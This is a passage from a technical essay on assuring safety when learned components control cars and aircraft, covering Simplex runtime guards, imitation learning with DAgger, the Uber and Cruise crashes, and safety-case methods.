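The height needed to recover from a dive depends strongly on how steep the dive is. An aircraft pulling up at 5 g has about 4 g left to curve its path after supporting its own weight. At 250 m/s, the curve has a radius of about 1,600 m. If rolling upright takes a second, the aircraft loses about 340 m recovering from a 30-degree dive and about 1,000 m from a 60-degree dive. A system that took over at a fixed height would either act too late in the steep dive or interrupt ordinary low flying, and pilots would be tempted to turn it off if it kept interrupting them.

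The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. The evidence is strong in cases where the pilot was unconscious, because nothing else would have pulled the aircraft up. The conditions are unusually favourable, since the ground stays still, engineers can map it beforehand, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

Experiments with learned controllers have been on a smaller scale. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a rotating arm, with a standard linear controller as backup. The system computed xᵀPx every two milliseconds and switched to the linear controller when the value reached 1. It switched back only when the value fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers would not keep alternating. When the experimenters pushed the pole hard, the network drove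 it towards instability, and the linear controller brought it back.

This guard checked the pole's current state instead of predicting the next one, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not apply to the machine they built, although no failure occurred in their experiments.

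The experimenters also guarded a rover driving along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the guard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, the experimenters doubled the speed commands coming from the network. The guard ran in a separate virtual machine with no internet connection, and it limited the speed near the walls, so the rover still finished the course without crashing.

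Jäger and colleagues tested how well a guard's guarantee, proved for a model, holds on a real machine. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path while they introduced faults into its controller. The guard predicted where the robot would be after the proposed command and switched if no backup controller could recover from there. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, they tried different look-ahead times with three arrangements of backup controllers on three curves.

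| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path, across arrangements and curves |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

The look-ahead that worked perfectly in simulation let the real robot stray up to eleven times the permitted distance. The equations left out wheel slip and motor lag, much as the adaptive controllers' proofs had left out the plant's fast behaviour. Only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within the limit every time, but the experimenters found it by trial and have no proof that it will always work. They suggest adding slip and lag to the model used in the proof.

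They then guarded a neural network that had learned to drive the robot by imitating a person. In three runs on an outdoor track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, and the guard stepped in about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds each time. Three runs show that the arrangement can work, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

### Something to check

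A guard's switching rule can enforce only a safety property that the guard can measure. It can easily check whether a vehicle keeps 1 m from a path, but not whether it drives considerately, because nobody has managed to define considerate driving.

Engineers usually respond by checking a stricter, simpler property. In a design called Perception Simplex, a self-driving car's guard checks only whether there is an obstacle ahead, not what it is, so the car stops for a pedestrian and a parked van alike. This works well for avoiding collisions, which depends mostly on knowing whether something is in the way.

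In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want to let a guard check more kinds of properties. They propose that vehicles and robots using large language models and similar systems turn their perceptions into an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships, which a Simplex guard could check against rules. They concede that errors in perception would carry over into the description, and their paper sets out a research agenda without testing the idea.

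### Trusting the state estimate

The braking guard showed that even a measurable property is no use if the measurement is wrong. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a testbed where model cars sometimes collided and the camera system that located them was unreliable. Crenshaw improved the system until it reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. The improved system also attached a confidence level to each location, and cars stopped when their location was too uncertain.

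Stopping when in doubt helps only if the system's confidence falls when its estimate is wrong. A sensor reading that is 10 m too long but reported with complete confidence would still cause the crash. Giving the guard its own sensor with different weaknesses is safer. The rover's guard, for example, used only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while the untrusted part of the system also used a camera. But both parts used the same lidar distances, so a faulty lidar would have caused errors in both.

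The machine may also have changed. A damaged aircraft has a different recoverable region from a healthy one, so a guard that uses the old region may switch too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, added a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model, and a second rule that switches to the backup controller when the departure is too large. The backup also tolerates some physical failures, but as with robust control, the designer must decide beforehand how large a failure it should handle.

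### Somewhere safe to go

The proofs assume that the system starts in a state where a safe action exists, and that this action leads to another such state. A car on a quiet road can usually satisfy this by stopping. Stopping is less likely to satisfy it on a level crossing, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent to stopping.

Designers can choose the fallback first and then restrict the machine to conditions in which the fallback works. Speed also matters, because a fallback that is certain to bring the plant back eventually may still be too slow. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticizes existing methods for designing backup controllers because they set no deadline for the recovery.

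Several fallbacks can enlarge the recoverable region, since one may work where another doesn't. Jäger and colleagues combined a slow backup controller that could recover from more states with a faster one that recovered sooner. In simulation, the pair let the untrusted controller stray slightly further before the guard had to switch, 0.44 m on average compared with 0.41 m for the better of the two alone. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, however, the pair broke the 1 m limit three times in 43 interventions, while the single controllers never did in 86. The violations occurred when the guard switched straight to the faster controller. The sample is small, but the result suggests that extra fallbacks can bring back some of the complexity that Simplex was meant to avoid.

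### The cost of needless braking

A guard can prevent every collision by never letting the car move, so its safety record means little without a measure of how often it interferes unnecessarily. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones narrower at the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide and wider zones would have caused many false stops.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this cost for Perception Simplex and tried to reduce it. The guard uses a conventional lidar method that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

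y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Taller obstacles are therefore detectable from further away, and the detection distance sets a speed limit. With the brakes and delay of the earlier example, a car that is sure of detecting an obstacle 39.3 m away can travel at 20 m/s, but if the distance is only 20 m, the limit falls to about 14 m/s.

They tested the guard in a driving simulator. The experiment was designed so that the learned driving system would fail to react to a stationary obstacle. They ran each arrangement ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

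| Arrangement | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided every time | Finished every route |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes finished | Finished 10% of routes |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes finished | Finished 70% of routes |

The original guard could not detect which lane an obstacle was in, so it usually braked to a halt even when the obstacle was not in the way. Each run ended once the car had stopped, which makes these unnecessary stops look worse than they would be on a road, where the car could set off again.

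Synergistic Simplex reduces needless braking by letting the guard use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The guard brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. In a separate test with a different simulator, the guard passed the obstacle information to the driving system and let it plan again before taking over. With this setup, the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

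Safety standards prohibit a guard from relying on unverified learned components, but Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection can be an exception. A car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, so the original guarantee already depended on correct lane detection, as it did on working brakes. They prove that the guard still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection works. The proof also assumes that sensors do not fail and that obstacles stand still, although it extends to obstacles moving away from the car.

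The exception matters when both kinds of detection fail at once. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a guard, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. If both errors occur, the chance of an accident is f₁ with the original guard and

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

with the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal. That is true if f₃ is small, but with f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the chance of an accident rises from 10% to about 50%.

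How much this matters in practice depends on how often the two errors happen together. In the proof, lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same camera and lidar data, and in the tested system both come from the same neural network, so glare or fog might well cause errors in both. The experiments could not show how often this happens, because the lane estimates were assumed to be correct.

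## Learned perception inside the loop, from the 2010s

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier method. Engineers then put such networks into cars to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. The network acts as a sensor. It supplies the controller with information about where the car is and what is nearby, so the control loop depends on the network as cruise control depends on the speedometer.

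### A sensor trained on examples

In a lane-keeping car, a network estimates from the camera image how far the car is from the lane's centre, and the controller steers to bring that estimate to zero. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If the network mistakes a seam in the road for a lane marking and places the centre a metre too far left, a good controller will steer the car 15 cm over the line and hold it there, with an error signal of zero. As with Black's amplifier, more loop gain would not help.

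A perception network's errors depend on what is in the image, whereas a speedometer that reads 10% high does so on every road, and a driver can find the fault with a stopwatch. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why the network's errors are hard to characterize. Training adjusts millions of numbers to reduce the average error on the examples, which guarantees nothing about new images. The network shouldn't be trusted on inputs its training data didn't cover, but nobody can say exactly what the data covered, because an image has so many pixels that every image is far from every other. Existing methods also have trouble telling whether a new image resembles the training examples, so the network may fail without any sign.

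On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent, while safety standards call for some critical subsystems to fail less than once in a billion. The National Academies committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a car has many frames in which to detect a pedestrian. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of missing the pedestrian, the chance of a miss in seven frames in a row would be 0.05⁷, which is below one in a billion.

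But the frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene to the same network. If one pedestrian in 1,000 looks so unlike the training examples that the network misses her in every frame, the chance of missing a pedestrian stays at about one in 1,000 however many frames the camera takes. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs similarly tended to fail on the same hard inputs.

### Nobody has specified a pedestrian

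A loop also needs a target, and a machine can use "keep clear of pedestrians" as one only if it can tell what a pedestrian is. Engineers may have gigabytes of labelled pictures for a network that recognises birds, but Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird.

"A person on foot" is an inadequate specification of a pedestrian because it leaves out someone in a wheelchair and doesn't settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts. The people who label a collection of pictures settle such cases only for the pictures in it. Testers can estimate the error rate by holding back some of these pictures from training and counting the system's errors on them, but they have no rule that determines the right answer for a new picture.

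A guard also can't check the label while the network runs, so the guard Bansal and colleagues built checks only whether an obstacle exists.

One property of a classifier N that engineers can state exactly is that small changes to an input x₀ should not change its answer:

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

Researchers have put a lot of work into verifying that small changes to an image don't change a network's classification of it, partly, as Goodloe says, because they have so few other properties to verify. This property is useful because tiny changes can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. But a network can have this property and still be wrong, for example if it classifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag under every small change to the image.

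### One mistake leads to another

Engineers can also train a network to choose the actions. In imitation learning, the network learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation, from recordings of what an expert did in each one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that standard training methods assume the inputs in use will come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption fails because a policy's own actions determine what it sees next.

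Good drivers rarely point the car at the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover when it happens. A policy trained on these recordings may steer either way if it drifts into that position, and its designer no longer knows whether its corrections will reduce the error or increase it.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations the expert reached, and T the number of steps in the task. Assume the worst, that after its first mistake the policy gets every remaining step wrong. If errors are equally likely at every step, the first one comes at step t with a probability of about ε and spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

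ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

The total is higher if the errors come early. A policy that fails at the first step with probability εT, and never fails in any other situation the expert encounters, has the same average error rate. Its expected cost is εT × T, or εT², which Ross and Bagnell proved is the maximum for that error rate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a much better bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches on its own. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uεT.

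Take a policy that makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds, so that T is 1,000, and errs once in 10,000 decisions.

| Where the error rate of 0.0001 applies, and what follows a mistake | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| The policy's own situations; a mistake costs one step | 0.1 |
| The policy's own situations; a mistake costs ten steps | 1 |
| The expert's situations; no recovery, errors spread evenly | About 48 |
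| The expert's situations; no recovery, all errors at the first step | 100 |

A test that replayed the expert's recordings would give all four the same score. The better bound depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake, such as drifting within a lane. If even the expert couldn't undo the mistake, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

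Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which is itself a feedback loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and have the expert label every situation it gets into with the right action.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train again.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best.

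One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the policy that only copied the expert kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped early, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

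The 0.1 in the table is correct only if a policy can be as accurate in its own situations as in the expert's. DAgger guarantees only a policy nearly as good as the best one available for all the situations encountered in training, so if no available policy handles them well, DAgger's won't either. The learner also has to make mistakes for the expert to correct, which is easier to allow in a game than on a road.

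In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to T rather than T² if training penalises the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This holds when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses a single policy at every step, of a type that could match the expert exactly. Under these conditions DAgger has no general advantage. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate after adjusting the scores for length.

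Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles. They constructed plants that return to rest on their own after a disturbance, and an expert who controls them smoothly. Any smooth imitator trained only on the expert's recordings can still make an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, because the recordings fit two different plants and the correction that steadies one destabilises the other. In their simulation, all the learned policies eventually did worse than applying no control.

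The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues' result requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for button presses but not for a continuous action such as choosing an angle. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a worst case, and the simulated walker, whose actions are also continuous, was evidently not one. They also found that copying works if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and that in their simulations it helped to let the policy choose several actions at once and carry them out without new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Using less feedback helped because the plant was stable by itself and the learned corrections destabilized it.

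### Why a good plan can miss the turn

Developers of self-driving software often test it on recordings. The model receives a frame from a real drive and plans the next few seconds, but the car never follows the plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this kind of test, called open-loop, can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect the input it receives next.

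Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, compared planning from recorded frames with driving in simulation on ordinary turns at junctions. Four leading models planned between 86 and 95% of turns correctly from recorded frames. The same models then drove in three simulators built from real driving data, where they completed only 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was looser. Replays of the human drivers passed on 88 to 100% of turns. In nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, and most often it left the road.

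One model's error rate was measured both on recorded frames and when it drove from its own positions, which is the comparison that Ross and Bagnell's argument calls for. Inside junctions, its planned position two seconds ahead was outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3% of recorded frames, compared with 12% when the model was driving.

The models could steer well enough, but they failed turns because they did not reliably correct small errors in heading. Turning the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. When the researchers instead corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, they fixed 36 of 71 failed turns. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed three.

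Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model that hardly managed turns at all.

| Stage | Turns passed in the simulator used for training |
|---|---|
| Original lane-keeping model | 19% |
| After training on recorded drives | 51% |
| After DAgger in the simulator | 76% |

The model also improved in the two simulators it had not trained in, from 11 to 56% and from 3 to 47%. DAgger accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers left out the examples from the policy's own situations, the pass rates fell by 9 to 15 percentage points. They also tried pushing the car off its line and teaching the model to steer back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that had trained equally long without them, but it passed no more turns when driving by itself. Practising recovery from mistakes invented by engineers may not help much with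 those a policy actually makes.

The expert can be at fault too. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, checked a commonly used expert, a program with access to everything in the simulated scene. About 30% of the plans it made in the moments before a collision would not have prevented the collision. It usually just braked along a fixed route, even when only swerving would have worked. It could also react to things the learner's camera couldn't see, which teaches the learner to act on information it doesn't have.

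The expert was changed so that it could swerve as well as brake, was limited to the learner's field of view, and took over close to the last moment when a collision was still avoidable. The takeover rule resembles the switching rule of a Simplex guard, applied during training. In simulation, the changes together raised the model's score on long routes from 22 to 44 out of 100 and its success rate in unfamiliar scenarios from 55% to 66%.

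Open-loop tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores from both kinds of test. The distance between the planned and the human path was almost no help in predicting how well a model would drive. A newer open-loop score, which checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test did (rank correlation 0.90). Eight models is a small sample, however, and a score can rank models correctly without showing that all of them turn badly.

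### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
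|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

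The sensors measured her position well enough throughout, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, which showed she was crossing, to predict her path. It treated an object without a history as stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The delay used up the time available for braking. The car was travelling at about 45 mph and was roughly 110 m away when it first detected her. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², which would stop the car in just under 30 m if the brakes took hold at once. She was still about 50 m away with 2.6 seconds left, but only about 28 m away with 1.5 seconds left. At that distance, even a guard that braked as soon as it found something in the car's path would have been at its limit.

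The system did not predict that the car would hit her until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. Full braking at that point could still have cut the impact speed to around 17 mph, but the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently.

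Learned perception therefore weakened two more conditions of feedback, time and authority. The brakes were strong enough and the computer was fast enough, but the engineers didn't trust the measurement, so they restricted when and how hard the system could brake. They had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while their system was driving. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17.

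Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

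### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's recall notice to the US road safety regulator explained that the car did this because its software had classified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after such a collision, which is usually sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras but that the software had not kept track of them. Exponent also thought that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have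 driven on without checking.

Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but it increased the danger. Proving that the car would pull over correctly would not have helped, because the decision to do so was based on a wrong estimate of where the woman was. Staying put after any collision would have been safer for her, although a fleet that did this would block more roads. Cruise changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after a crash like this one, and recalled 950 cars.

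Feedback to the regulators also failed. Cruise's staff played them a video of the crash but didn't point out the dragging, and at some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

### The person as backup

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained what is wrong with the old solution of putting a person in charge of a machine's failures. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator must watch for rare failures, but even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and they need those skills most when something unusual has gone wrong.

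Bainbridge also pointed out that a working control loop hides a developing fault by compensating for its effects. The operator sees normal readings until the loop can no longer compensate, and then takes over a machine in a much worse state than those readings suggested.

Researchers have since measured how long drivers need to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 54 m. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone and faster if the situation was urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over with no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also need time to regain full control once their hands are on the wheel; Merat and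 colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle.

In most such studies an alarm tells the driver to take over. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the operator would have had to notice the danger without it, and watching the road may not be enough to do that. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. An obstacle then appeared that the car did not avoid. Twenty-one people hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to react.

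There is also good evidence that drivers can stay alert while using driver assistance. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, handed over control or the driver took over. Almost half involved some difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the drivers had stayed alert enough to deal with it. Because the study observed everyday driving, its result is in some ways more convincing than that of a test-track experiment.

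The main difference is probably how often the automation failed. Autopilot at the time needed correcting so often that its owners knew its weaknesses and stayed in practice, while the test-track car drove perfectly until the one moment when the driver had to intervene. If so, supervision gets worse as the automation improves. The Tesla study is also too small to show how drivers cope with rare events. Even if drivers had handled all 9,000 difficult moments correctly, that would rule out only a failure rate above about one in 3,000, with 95% confidence.

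## Assuring learned components in cars and aircraft

If people supervise reliable automation badly, a driverless car needs another safeguard against the mistakes of its learned parts. Reviewers would normally look for one by checking the design against a specification. David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis argued in *Autonomics* (2020) that engineers did not yet know how to do this for autonomous systems. Engineers lacked an adequate language for specifying how a machine should decide in unforeseeable situations, and a settled way to combine hand-written models with learned ones. The paper called for a shared engineering foundation, but companies and regulators have had to make decisions without one.

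### Where to put the trust

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches. In the "dependability" approach, engineers give a learned component little or no credit and surround it with simpler guards, as Simplex does. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to justify confidence in the component itself through training, testing and analysis. Most projects fall somewhere between, depending on how much the safety case relies on the learned component behaving well.

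Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end. Failure-free testing for t hours supports only a failure rate of about 3/t, so confidence in critical systems has to come mainly from understanding how they work. Developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, and nobody understands its millions of weights well enough to explain why its next output will be correct. Engineers had a similar problem with bought-in software of unknown quality in critical systems, and dealt with it in much the same way.

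How much this matters depends on how safe the machine has to be. The National Academies committee defines safety as risk below the level society tolerates, and that level varies with the use. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, a little over ten per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be a hundred or even a thousand times safer than that. A hundredfold improvement would mean about one death per 10 billion miles. They quote Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's present road deaths, would be a disaster.

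Guards work best when they don't need learned perception. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and conventional guidance can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the system's task to make such a guard possible. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise other road users.

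In traffic, a guard that checks each of a car's planned manoeuvres against a map of its surroundings cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has left off the map. An emergency brake with its own simple sensor avoids this problem, but it acts late and hard, and braking prevents only some accidents. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that they are torn, because drivers might not accept the guards that engineers could assure, and nobody can assure the guards that drivers might accept.

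This is also the best argument for the trustworthiness side. Learned perception can detect dangers that a simple sensor misses, and it can detect a danger earlier, so the car can slow down gently. If even the guard needs learned perception, someone has to find grounds for trusting it. Even in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve, a guard that can swerve has to detect what is beside the car as well as what is ahead. This weakens one possible defence of simple guards, that the variety of accidents hardly matters by then.

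Bloomfield and Rushby's compromise comes from nuclear power stations, which usually have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system. A car could similarly have a learned driver, a separate learned safety layer and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driver classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to run over it. The safety layer, which detects only an unidentified obstruction, could change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The safety layer then only needs to make emergency stops tolerably rare, and testing can support a claim that it does. This arrangement is sensible for accidents that braking can prevent, but the car would still depend on its learned layers to avoid a collision from the side.

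### Looking for failures on purpose

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, thinks developers could justify much more confidence in learned components than they usually do. His paper *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) criticises the habit of collecting as much data as possible, often data gathered for another purpose. Such data may cover some conditions poorly, and in those conditions the system's error can be arbitrarily large.

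Dietterich recommends collecting examples where the system is likely to fail. One method, AdvSim, starts from a recorded drive and searches for changes to the movement of one or more nearby vehicles that cause a collision or another violation. It simulates what the car's lidar would have detected and runs the driving software on the result. In the experiment Dietterich describes, the changes raised the number of collisions by 376%. Retraining on the altered scenes reduced collisions to 17.7% of cases. That rate is still high, although AdvSim had selected these scenes for their difficulty.

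A simulation full of dangerous scenes exaggerates the overall risk, so testers have to correct for how often they chose each scene:

risk = average over all runs of (harm × P/Q)

Testers can simulate rare scenes more often than they occur in real driving, then correct for this by multiplying the harm in each run by P/Q. Harm is 1 if the run ended in an accident and 0 if it didn't, P is the scene's probability in real driving, and Q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose dense fog occurs on one drive in 10,000, but the testers put it in half of their 1,000 runs, and 50 of the foggy runs end in an accident. Each accident counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated risk from fog is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one accident in 100,000 drives. With ordinary random sampling, the testers would probably have seen no fog in 1,000 runs.

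Dietterich cites a study of a runway detector in which a search of this kind placed 57% of its samples in conditions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling. The method makes testing much more efficient, but the accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on P. If fog is ten times as common as the testers think, its contribution to their estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also omits any hazard that nobody put into the simulator.

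### Limiting where the machine works

The simplest way to reduce the number of unknown situations a system encounters is to limit the conditions in which it operates. Engineers specify these conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, in an operational design domain. The National Academies committee points out that safety cases depend on these limits, because their evidence applies to environments like those the designers considered. Robotaxi companies expand city by city partly for this reason. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, lists driverless mileage for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

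A car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, since fog can arrive during a journey. Engineers therefore have to assure the component that detects this, and the car needs a fallback that works outside the domain.

A more serious difficulty is that designers define the domain by roads and weather, but a network's weaknesses may have little to do with either. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was on a San Francisco street where it had permission to drive. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a person thrown under the wheels by another car.

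Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using much smaller domains, called micro-ODDs, each with its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, forward radar linked to the emergency brake might be enough. On a highway, a camera that looks further ahead and doesn't rely on learned perception could limit the car's speed instead. This should reduce false alarms and make interventions gentler, but another assured component has to recognise which domain the car is in. They think this task is simple enough to do without AI, though they do not report a test.

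### A safety case that can be proved wrong

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and requires the developer to provide a safety case. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use.

Suppose the main claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it comes within a metre of a pedestrian at most once every 10,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10,000 miles should produce at most about 100 of these events. If it produces 150, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the engineers know that part of their argument is wrong before anyone has been hurt. If the total is normal but one car accounts for eight of the events, that car probably has a dirty or faulty sensor.

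Here feedback checks the design assurance, a task that an ordinary safety case leaves to its next reviewer. The measurement is again the weakness. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian also fails to record that it passed too close, so poor perception can make the indicator look better. An operator could have people or a different perception system check some of the recordings.

Zheng and colleagues want to attach similar claims to individual components. A perception system would come with a contract stating the sensor quality, weather and delay under which its output should be reliable, and it would have to report "unknown" when those conditions did not hold. The rest of the car could then respond to that report instead of relying on a bad estimate. The contract helps only if the system can detect that the conditions have changed, which is often the hard part.

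### Learning assurance in aviation

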